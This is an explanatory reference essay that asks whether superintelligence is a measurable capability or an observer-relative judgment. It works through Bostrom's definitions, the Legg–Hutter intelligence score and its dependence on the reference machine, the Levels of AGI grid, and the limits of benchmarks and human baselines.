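# Is "Superintelligence" a Measurable Capability or an Observer's Perspective?

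## What "superintelligence" means and what is in dispute

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of intellect far beyond that of humans in almost every kind of thinking, from science and planning to dealing with other people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is superintelligence in a machine. People disagree about when ASI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. They also disagree, less visibly, about whether the word refers to a property of the system, which tests could in principle detect, or to how a result looks to someone who cannot see how the system reached it.

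Suppose a computer prints a proof of a theorem that mathematicians expected to stay open for decades, and a proof checker (a program that verifies every logical step) accepts it. Ben sees only the printout, but Clara ran the job and has the logs. Over two weeks, the system wrote 400,000 attempts, the checker rejected nearly all of them, and the system built new attempts from the fragments that had passed. The final proof joins two lemmas from the 1970s that nobody had thought to combine. Ben calls the machine superintelligent, while Clara says it ran a long search with a good filter.

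The story is invented but close to reality. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists what frontier AI models can now do with a great deal of computing power, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written in a form that a proof checker can verify.

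Under the capability view (this reference's term), Ben and Clara disagree about a fact. The machine's ability is the same whoever describes it, so at most one of them has described it correctly. Under the observer view, they could both be right, because each is reporting how the proof relates to what he or she knows.

### The main definitions

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". So the machine has to beat the best individual at each activity, and it has to do so at all of them. Good drew a consequence: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. (That consequence needs much less than the definition supplies. A machine that beat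 everyone at designing machines, and was hopeless at conversation, would do.)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the usual source for the modern term. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and the fields he has in mind range from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with people. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, Bostrom argued, they are not intellects and do badly at many things that a single brain does easily. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

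Most people now quote the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) uses its wording, an intellect far above "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a second definition from the book, intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", and adds that Bostrom concedes it is vague. The second definition replaces "humans" with "the best current human minds" and "virtually all domains" with "many". These changes don't matter for a machine that is far ahead of everybody at everything, but they could affect whether a machine counts as superintelligent if it is ahead in most domains and behind in a few.

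Bostrom then distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at jobs that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A group can now qualify as a superintelligence, which reverses part of what Bostrom wrote in 1998, but today's firms still fall short. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, reports that under Bostrom's definition the group must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains.

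Some of these forms are easier to measure than others. According to the guide, someone running at ten times normal speed would probably find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. For quality, it is not obvious what "ten times" would even mean. This is a problem for measuring superintelligence, because quality is probably what most people mean by the word.

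Wilks argues that speed does not amount to intelligence, since very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. He is right about speed by itself, but a speed superintelligence has to do everything a human mind does, and no calculator comes near that. His more serious objection is to Bostrom's claim that each form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks replies that AI improved through better theories and algorithms, together with more capacity, and not through faster processors alone. But Bostrom's claim is about what a fast mind might invent given enough time, and the history of processors is weak evidence about that.

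Genewein and colleagues use artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. Their threshold is the performance of large collectives of human experts, which is well above that of any single expert. The threshold for AGI is lower, at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, though they expect even the first AGI to be superhuman at many of them.

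### Brilliance in one field

None of these definitions lets Ben infer superintelligence from one proof, which shows, at most, extraordinary skill in one branch of mathematics. Sotos uses the term "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, such as a protein-folding predictor or a pocket calculator. Some writers prefer "narrow superintelligence", but Sotos rejects that phrase because it corrupts the definition that Good and Bostrom gave. His point is fair, since even adding machines would count as superintelligent under that usage. Genewein and colleagues also exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain.

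Sotos illustrates the contrast with a diagram of twenty hypothetical domains. The savant beats the human in two. The superintelligence beats the human in seventeen and falls short in three, so "virtually all" allows for some weaknesses.

A system's performance on some tasks does not establish its general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that an excellent IQ test score does not justify any assumption about abilities outside the kind of task tested. Odd errors also do not prove, by themselves, that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A person who can prove hard theorems can usually also read a contract and plan a journey. We rely on this pattern whenever we judge people by samples of their work, but it may not hold for machines.

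### The two views

The capability view defines superintelligence relative to a range of tasks and a comparison group, meaning the humans the system must beat, with their tools and time. Once these are fixed, whether the system is superintelligent depends, on this view, only on how well it and the group would do at those tasks. Adequate testing could in principle reveal the answer.

On the observer view, whether something counts as superintelligent depends on what the person judging it can see, predict or understand. The claim that a machine is superintelligent is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the observer. Two people who know different things about the same system can give opposite answers and both be correct.

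The two views disagree about what changes if Ben is given the logs while the machine, its output, the comparison group and the tasks all stay the same. On the capability view, Ben has more evidence, but the fact he was trying to judge has not changed. On the observer view, his earlier statement may have been true when he made it and may be false now.

The story of the proof cannot by itself settle which view is right, because someone who holds the capability view can also side with Clara. Her logs are evidence about performance. They show that the machine needed a checker to reject its bad attempts, which gives some reason to doubt that it would do as well at diplomacy, where nobody has a checker. On the capability view, then, Ben overrated the machine, while on the observer view he rated it correctly from his perspective.

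Three technical terms help describe what happened in Clara's fortnight. *Optimisation* is any process that steers towards outcomes ranking high by some standard, including search, selection, training and design. The logs are a record of it. A *harness* is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and it is the obvious instrument for anyone who holds the capability view. However, the harness can change the score. The model in its harness printed a good proof, but with a single attempt and no harness it would very likely have printed a bad one. Anyone scoring "the system" must therefore first specify whether it includes the harness.

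People who argue publicly about superintelligence mostly take the capability view for granted. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark says that people are close to being outsmarted, while the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Both are making claims about what the systems can do. Others doubt that there is a clear concept to argue over. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated the scaling of AI models with the psychologist Steven Pinker, a main point of disagreement was whether there is any coherent concept of superintelligence. Aaronson gave a qualified yes but admitted that he could not supply necessary and sufficient conditions.

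### Relative to what?

Both camps can agree that superintelligence is "relative", but their agreement means little until they say what it is relative to. There are at least three possibilities.

Whether a machine is superintelligent depends on the comparison group, just as a man of 1.85 metres is tall in most offices and short on a professional basketball team. Definitions already differ over the group. Good compares the machine with the cleverest individual. The petition of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants superintelligence development halted, uses "all humans", as CBS News reports it, which could mean each human individually or all humans combined. Tegmark's own example of something that "would certainly count" is a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined. Laws and forecasting questions have to specify the group in writing. The group also improves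 over time, as Genewein and colleagues note, because people acquire better tools and textbooks, so a machine could stop being superintelligent without changing. Once the group and date are specified, two observers should get the same answer, so this dependence is not a matter of the observer's perspective.

The measurer also chooses the tasks and how much each one counts. Suppose a system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in negotiation, and the best human scores 60 in both. If the two tasks count equally, the system wins by 65 to 60. If the measurer thinks negotiation matters more, and gives it a weight of 0.7 and mathematics 0.3, the system loses by 55 to 60 with the same scores. If the system had scored 65 in negotiation, it would have won under every weighting, which is known as dominance. Definitions that require superiority in "virtually all" domains come close to requiring dominance,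 and this is much of their appeal. But they still allow some weak domains, so someone who cared mostly about the three in Sotos's diagram could rank the human higher.

The problem would disappear if intelligence were a single quantity, like mass. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses three different conceptions of intelligence, one of which treats it as a quantity measurable along a single dimension. The Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure, produces a single number by averaging performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. For some purposes, a single number is unnecessary. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, credits the philosopher David Chalmers with showing that the argument for runaway progress is not weakened if "intelligence" is a confusingly weighted grab-bag of capabilities, provided that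 better technology can keep raising some of the key ones.

The total doesn't depend on what an observer knows about the machine, so it would stay the same if Ben were given the logs. A person does pick the weights, but that person doesn't need to know how the machine works, and once the weights are written down, anybody can calculate the total.

The remaining kind of relativity is to what an onlooker knows, and only this kind is the observer view proper. "Surprising" is relative in this way. A birthday party surprises the guest of honour but not the people who planned it, so it makes no sense to ask whether the party is surprising in itself. If "superintelligent" is a word like that, choosing a comparison group and weights will not settle whether it applies, because the answer also depends on what the judge knows. The argument "every test needs a human baseline and a choice of tasks, so superintelligence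 is in the eye of the beholder" is therefore invalid, because needing a comparison group and weights does not make the result depend on the observer's knowledge.

Even on the observer view, whether something is superintelligent is a matter of fact rather than taste, though the fact depends on what the observer knows. In the same way, an encrypted message is readable to whoever holds the key and gibberish to everyone else. Ben can be wrong about whether, given what he knew, he could have foreseen the proof or followed how the machine reached it. He might think it was beyond him when in fact he knew both lemmas and would have joined them himself in an afternoon.

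The philosopher John Searle used a similar phrase for a different idea. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, he distinguished what exists regardless of what we think from what is "observer-relative". A computer's answer of "4" to "2 + 2" means nothing without a human to interpret it, according to COVE's summary of the review, *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's line that superintelligent computers have "literally speaking, no intelligence". His objection applies equally to a pocket calculator and an ASI. It also applies equally to Clara's and Ben's readings of the proof, and giving Ben the logs would not affect it.

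## A formal measure of intelligence and what it leaves to choice

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the Legg–Hutter score to measure the intelligence of any kind of machine with a single number. They wanted an absolute scale. IQ gives a person's position within a group, so a machine's IQ would change whenever the group did. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses experts' definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses it as a formula.

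### Building the score

An *agent* here is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An *environment* receives the actions and returns an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. The agent learns its goal only through the reward, as a dog does in training.

Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, and no strategy does better. With biased coins, a good agent would notice the bias after a while and change its guess.

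The next step is to say how well an agent does in one environment, and there is already a choice to make. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds it trails by 900 to 936. The usual remedy is to count later rewards for less, by a fixed factor per round. But a factor of 0.95 makes anything beyond about 20 rounds nearly irrelevant, and Legg and Hutter did not want a definition with an adjustable setting. So they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and they measure an agent by its expected total. (The trade-off between early and late rewards is still there, but now it is built into each environment.)

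Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" to be every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so the score can't count them all equally, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want the score to reward agents, on average, for guessing as we do.

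They measure simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. The K of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a small K, because a short program with a loop prints them. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have no such shortcut, so their shortest program is about as long as the record of the flips. A program can also describe an environment, so an environment has a K too. Its weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about a millionth.

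The score of an agent π (pi) is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in the environment μ (mu), and the sum runs over all computable environments.

The score ranks some simple agents sensibly. Legg and Hutter describe a crude learner that records its observations, actions and rewards in a table. It takes the action that looks best nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. They argue that it outscores Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because Deep Blue can only play chess. That ranking fits the decision to exclude savants from the definition of superintelligence.

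They could not say how a person would score. They suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses. This makes the score awkward to use for defining *super*intelligence, since the scale has no human reference point.

An agent's score does not depend on how it gets its rewards. Legg and Hutter say that a clever algorithm and an enormous table of precomputed answers would deserve the same score if they performed equally well. Unlike definitions that refer to an observer, the formula has no term for what an observer knows. A single success, even a striking one, also adds little to the score. In another of their examples, a stranger hands you a $10 note each time you say "yes", and on the thirteenth "yes" he shoots you. Saying "yes" was still the intelligent choice, even though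 a fool who said "no" would have survived by luck.

### The best possible agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design that Hutter had worked out earlier and from which the score derives. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one a starting probability of 2^(−K). After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then considers all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It explores only when what it might learn is likely to increase its reward. AIXI has the highest weighted average across environments, although a specialised program could beat it at a particular game.

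Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string, you would have to know what all the shorter programs eventually print, and there is no general method for telling which of the long-running ones will ever stop. The score also depends on K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, so a practical test has to approximate it. The natural way is to generate random programs as environments, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length.

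Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's top score. Such an agent only needs to store AIXI's first moves in a table long enough that the remaining rewards hardly count. Unlike the 2007 version of the measure, theirs discounts later rewards. The proof shows that such a table exists but doesn't provide a way to fill it in.

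Genewein and colleagues use this theory to argue that machine intelligence is a continuum, with AGI somewhere along it, ASI much further up, and AIXI at the end. Because the scale is continuous, they see no need to set exact thresholds for AGI and ASI, as long as the two are far apart. They say their use of the score "is not literal" and serves to ground the discussion formally. This means they haven't scored any system, and they place AGI and ASI on the scale by intuition.

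The argument makes it hard to think of human intelligence as a natural limit. It can't show how fast real systems will improve, and Genewein and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say that known brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains, and that real systems may be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. They also note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a model's architecture and training method rather than with the finished model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of data. Even an exact score would therefore not be enough to determine whether a particular chatbot is superintelligent.

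### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take a page in another. K therefore depends on the choice of *reference machine*, the bare computer that runs the programs. It must be a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given a suitable interpreter, but there are infinitely many of those.

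The standard defence is that the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of the interpreter to each K. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the probabilities from two machines differ by no more than constant factors, and that theorists prove only what holds on every machine. This works well for prediction. Changing the machine alters the number of mistakes made in predicting a computable sequence by no more than a constant, because the evidence eventually outweighs the starting probabilities.

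A ranking of agents, however, can depend on the choice of machine. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a finite version of the score, with a fixed list of tasks and a weight for each. Suppose there are two tasks, and agent X scores 0.9 on task A and 0.2 on task B, while agent Y scores 0.4 and 0.8. If A takes one bit to describe and B takes two, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and X wins by 0.50 to 0.40. On a machine where A takes two bits and B takes one, the weights swap, and Y wins by 0.50 to 0.325. Each description length changes by only one bit here, but an interpreter of 100 bits would allow a weight to change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

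Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a new reference machine could change which of two agents is more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for capable agents and simple machines, and they still listed "objective" among the measure's properties. Eight years later Hutter, with Jan Leike, showed how large the effect can be when nobody restricts the machine. They prove the following, where ε is any positive margin, however small, and a *policy* is a complete rule for acting:

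- For any computable policy, there is a machine on which it scores within ε of the maximum. This includes the policy of doing nothing.
- For any AIXI, there is a machine other than its own on which it scores at most ε, although the best policy there scores at least 1 − ε.
- For any machine used for scoring, there is an AIXI built on a different machine that scores within ε of the minimum.
- If only a fixed number of steps count, there is a machine on which every policy gets the same score.

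The first result relies on a trap, an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. A program can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum, and on a suitable machine that program is so short that the environment gets most of the weight. On that machine the best policy is to do nothing, unless the expected reward from doing nothing is already close to zero. An AIXI built on such a machine would never discover that the trap isn't real, because it would never take the action that could show this.

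The second result is even simpler to prove. The proof uses a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward. A similar choice of machine can reverse almost any single comparison between two agents. If the agents would ever act differently in a situation that both can reach, while there are still rewards to earn, one machine can give more weight to environments that reward the first agent's choice, and another to environments that reward the second's.

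Even the continuum depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter give 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment in which the first move decides everything, and then no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999. (An agent that tossed a coin to pick its first move could land in the gap, but their policies don't toss coins.)

They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", by which they mean that it depends on the choice of machine, which is a choice of weights. This does not by itself support the observer view. The theorems do weaken the case for deriving the one correct scale of intelligence from mathematics alone.

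### Natural machines and human tasks

All these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter call the ones behind the first and last results unnatural, and their proofs don't show that switching between two sensible machines would change whether a person ranks as more intelligent than a thermostat. The obvious reply is to restrict the choice to natural machines, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural".

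Legg and Hutter suggested using only machines with few internal states and symbols. They reported that the order of their simple example agents changed little across natural choices of machine, which is encouraging but not a proof. Markus Müller instead tried rating machines by how easily other machines can simulate them and looked for a stable set of ratings, but according to Leike and Hutter, none exists.

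One could also require that a natural machine be able to run some trusted machine using only a short interpreter, and that the trusted machine be able to run it the same way. Someone still has to choose the trusted machine. The interpreter lengths that Leike and Hutter give suggest that the test may also be too weak, because the machine with the trap could pass it. With ε at one in a thousand, that machine needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary one. In the other direction, the length grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, and "do nothing" is about as simple as a policy can be. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is that any family of machines with properties that make them good for learning from data can't be one that allows arbitrary weights.

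In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) abandons neutrality and uses a language model as the reference machine. A description is short if the model assigns it a high probability, so complexity reflects human language and culture. His test asks AI systems to continue sequences, such as a list of countries clockwise around the Mediterranean from Italy. An item's difficulty is a measure of how improbable a hint the reference model needs to continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes.

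He repeated the exercise with three small reference models, and the choice of model still mattered. Of 151 generated items, 51 qualified for use with one model, 38 with another and 32 with the third. The choice also affected how the tested systems ranked by the difficulty at which their fitted success rate falls to one third. With either of the two larger reference models, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first and Claude Opus 5 second. But Claude Fable 5.1 is behind Gemini 3.8 Flash with one of them (165 bits to 171) and ahead with the other (174 to 162). Some of this could be noise, since the sets of items were small and not identical. The pattern is roughly what Legg and Hutter expected of sensible reference machines, with large gaps remaining and systems with similar scores changing places.

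Sequences are also an easier case than the full score, because continuing a list involves no traps. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it looks only one step ahead, since it then ignores any threat of later punishment. Hernández-Orallo's test avoids their worst results partly because it leaves out the ability to act, which is part of intelligence. He acknowledges that the test covers only sequences and that its material is in English and leans towards Western culture.

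Another reply is to restrict the tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could keep only those of current or future human interest. One could drop the other tasks, which would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, or give them less weight. Either way, the traps would matter much less, because hardly anyone cares about an environment whose only purpose is to punish action. This reply is similar to changing the reference machine, since the choice of machine also determines which tasks count most. Genewein and colleagues describe that change as a softer way of restricting the environments.

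This seems the better reply for defining superintelligence, because it makes the choice openly. If the question is whether a machine far exceeds people at what people care about, it's not clear why simple tasks should count for more. Finding a treatment for malaria is no less important just because the task takes many bits to describe. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in decision-making across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. Without the razor, somebody has to choose the tasks and how much each one counts, just as the makers of statistical capability indices have to choose which benchmarks to include.

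### When the weights stop mattering

X and Y could swap ranks because each scored higher than the other in one environment. Another agent, Z, scores 0.95 in environment A and 0.9 in environment B.

| Agent | Score in A | Score in B | Total with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Total with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.6875 |

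Z beats X and Y in both environments, so it ranks first with any positive weights. Z is therefore the best of the three at these two tasks, regardless of the reference machine or whether Occam's razor is right.

But we can easily find a third task on which Z loses. X and Z score differently, so at some point they act differently. Let environment C give a reward of 1 to an agent that makes X's choice at that point, and 0 to an agent that makes Z's. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, X now beats Z by 0.75 to 0.70, so Z no longer dominates. Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments, no policy dominates any other, so AIXI does not dominate even an agent that does nothing. The environments in their proof are simple, so excluding only complicated tasks would not change this result.

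Environment C tests only whether an agent behaves like X, so any reasonable person would remove it from the list, but that means choosing which tasks count. A machine that beat every human at every task on a list would be superior under any weighting of those tasks, but adding one task at which some person does better would end its dominance.

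## What benchmarks and comparisons with humans can show

Nobody has a complete list of cognitive tasks, so any test for superintelligence has to use a sample. To get from a score of, say, 91 per cent on a set of law exam questions to the claim "superhuman in almost every domain", testers first have to choose tasks that represent legal work, which also includes interviewing clients and deciding when to settle. To measure human performance, they have to decide which people to test, how much time to give them and which books to allow. They also need a scoring method that can recognise an answer better than the best human one, which a fixed answer key can't do. Then they have to repeat all this for medicine, engineering, diplomacy and other fields, and combine the results into one verdict.

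### The Levels of AGI grid

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a standard way to state such judgments, called Levels of AGI. They rate a system on performance (how it compares with people at a task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that level). The examples are their own ratings from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
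|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online crowdwork, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
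| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100 per cent of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (this cell is ASI) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so Morris and colleagues compare a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent adults. This makes the levels harder to reach, but they don't always apply it. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, though by their own rule the comparison should be with people who can draw.

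A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they count as Emerging AGI. The rule works more like a minimum than an average, because strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in many others. Ben's machine, with its one proof, would get a high rating as a narrow system but no rating as a general one.

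Morris and colleagues leave the hardest choices open. They don't list the tasks, say which are compulsory or fix the share a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too and we still call them generally intelligent. They envisage a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. A system would qualify if it passed most of the tasks, including the new ones, on the assumption that any failures still undiscovered are too specialised to matter.

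*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that nobody has fixed a procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so whoever revises them can move the threshold just when it matters. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) offers graded levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the grid for treating generality as binary. A system that has mastered 40 of 100 tasks fits neither the narrow nor the general column well. Five grades of breadth would describe it better, but someone would still have to specify the 100 tasks.

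The grid is therefore a good format for stating a claim, but it doesn't provide evidence for one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, says that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### Which humans, with which tools

Showing that a machine has reached level 5 requires a different kind of evidence from level 4, although the two levels look only one percentile apart. If a machine beats 300 randomly chosen skilled adults at some task, we can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of skilled adults would beat it. If there are a million skilled adults, almost 10,000 of them could still be better than the machine. To show that it beats everyone, testers have to find the best person. Chess has tournaments for this, but skills such as calming a frightened patient have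 no equivalent.

"Better than 100 per cent of humans" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the machine beats the best specialist at every task, or only that no single person has a better overall record, even if some specialist beats the machine at each task. A machine at the 95th percentile of skilled adults in law, medicine, physics and a hundred other subjects would easily meet the second, weaker standard, because no human is that good at so many things. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but never above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Good's 1965 definition would exclude such a system.

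Many human baselines are lower than either of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of the levels. Its overall score varies greatly with the harness. The action counts are good evidence that the system is more efficient at these games than a typical player, but they don't show how it compares with the best player. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems against a well-educated adult, from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI. No score on that scale could establish superintelligence, because the scale ends below it.

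Researchers who compare an AI with people must also decide whether the people may use tools, and Morris and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that driver is the real alternative. The choice also matters for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids better than any scientist can. But a scientist with a laboratory and plenty of time can often determine the shape by experiment, and researchers judge AlphaFold's predictions against shapes found that way. So AlphaFold is far faster than people with laboratories, but not necessarily more accurate.

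If people may use AI as a tool, the human standard rises whenever AI improves. Genewein and colleagues describe an extreme case in which people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI to do it. They avoid this by limiting the humans to the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. Their ASI has to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. At ten times the speed, it would have about one year to outperform 20,000 experts who put in 200,000 person-years. Genewein and colleagues compare a group of this size to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, and they note that it could not first build an ASI to do the work.

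This keeps the standard fixed, but nobody can run the comparison, because it would mean assembling 20,000 experts and taking away everything invented since 2010. As a rough substitute, we could take a problem that a whole field worked on for a decade and see whether the machine does better. If the field solved the problem, though, a model trained on recent text has probably been trained on the solution. Problems that the field failed to solve are more useful, and a proof like the one on Ben's printout would be real evidence. Even then, we would rarely know how many people had seriously tried, and the number would usually be far below 20,000.

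Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which needs no date. Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. In a narrow domain such as chess, a grandmaster who advised Stockfish would probably add nothing. Because the definition lets people use the machine itself, better tools no longer cause a problem. Genewein and colleagues rejected it partly because it sets a higher bar, potentially much higher if people with AI tools can keep contributing far into the ASI range. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken idea that nobody would need humans any more. Even if people could add no useful thinking, it would still take people to get the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

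The first objection seems stronger to me than it may look, because a system could far surpass every unaided expert and still do slightly better with help from someone who knows a local fact. The second objection is that readers might misunderstand the definition, which a different name would partly fix.

### Persuasion and research

Some recent studies did use experts as the comparison group. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for donations. Money is a good measure of a social skill because it requires neither an answer key nor someone to rate the conversation. Clara had some reason to doubt that her theorem prover would do well at diplomacy, and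 results about other systems can't settle that. But they are evidence against the idea that machines will excel only where a proof checker can mark their work. Still, persuading people to donate is a small part of dealing with people. The amount raised in a conversation doesn't measure, for example, whether a mediator can keep the trust of two hostile sides for months.

AI agents did worse at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both of the study's cases. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the judges had their own work on the same questions to compare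 with, though they were also the people most likely to notice a bad result. The study still shows that conclusions about AI's abilities can depend on which parts of a job testers score. Someone who scored only the engineering would have reported that AI can do this research, even though the agents produced no answer the original authors could accept.

### When a test runs out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Some 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

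The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected it in June 2026, reducing it from 50 problems to 43. Errors in the original can't explain much of the rise. Even if half of its problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved two or three would have solved only about 10 per cent of the valid ones.

A saturated test can't distinguish a model slightly too good for it from one vastly too good. It also can't show how far a model surpasses people. The problems have known answers, so the specialists who wrote them could together get full marks, given enough time. A perfect score shows that the model matches that group on these problems and probably outperforms each member. To show that a model surpasses the whole group, testers would need problems whose answers nobody knows, and another way to check the answers.

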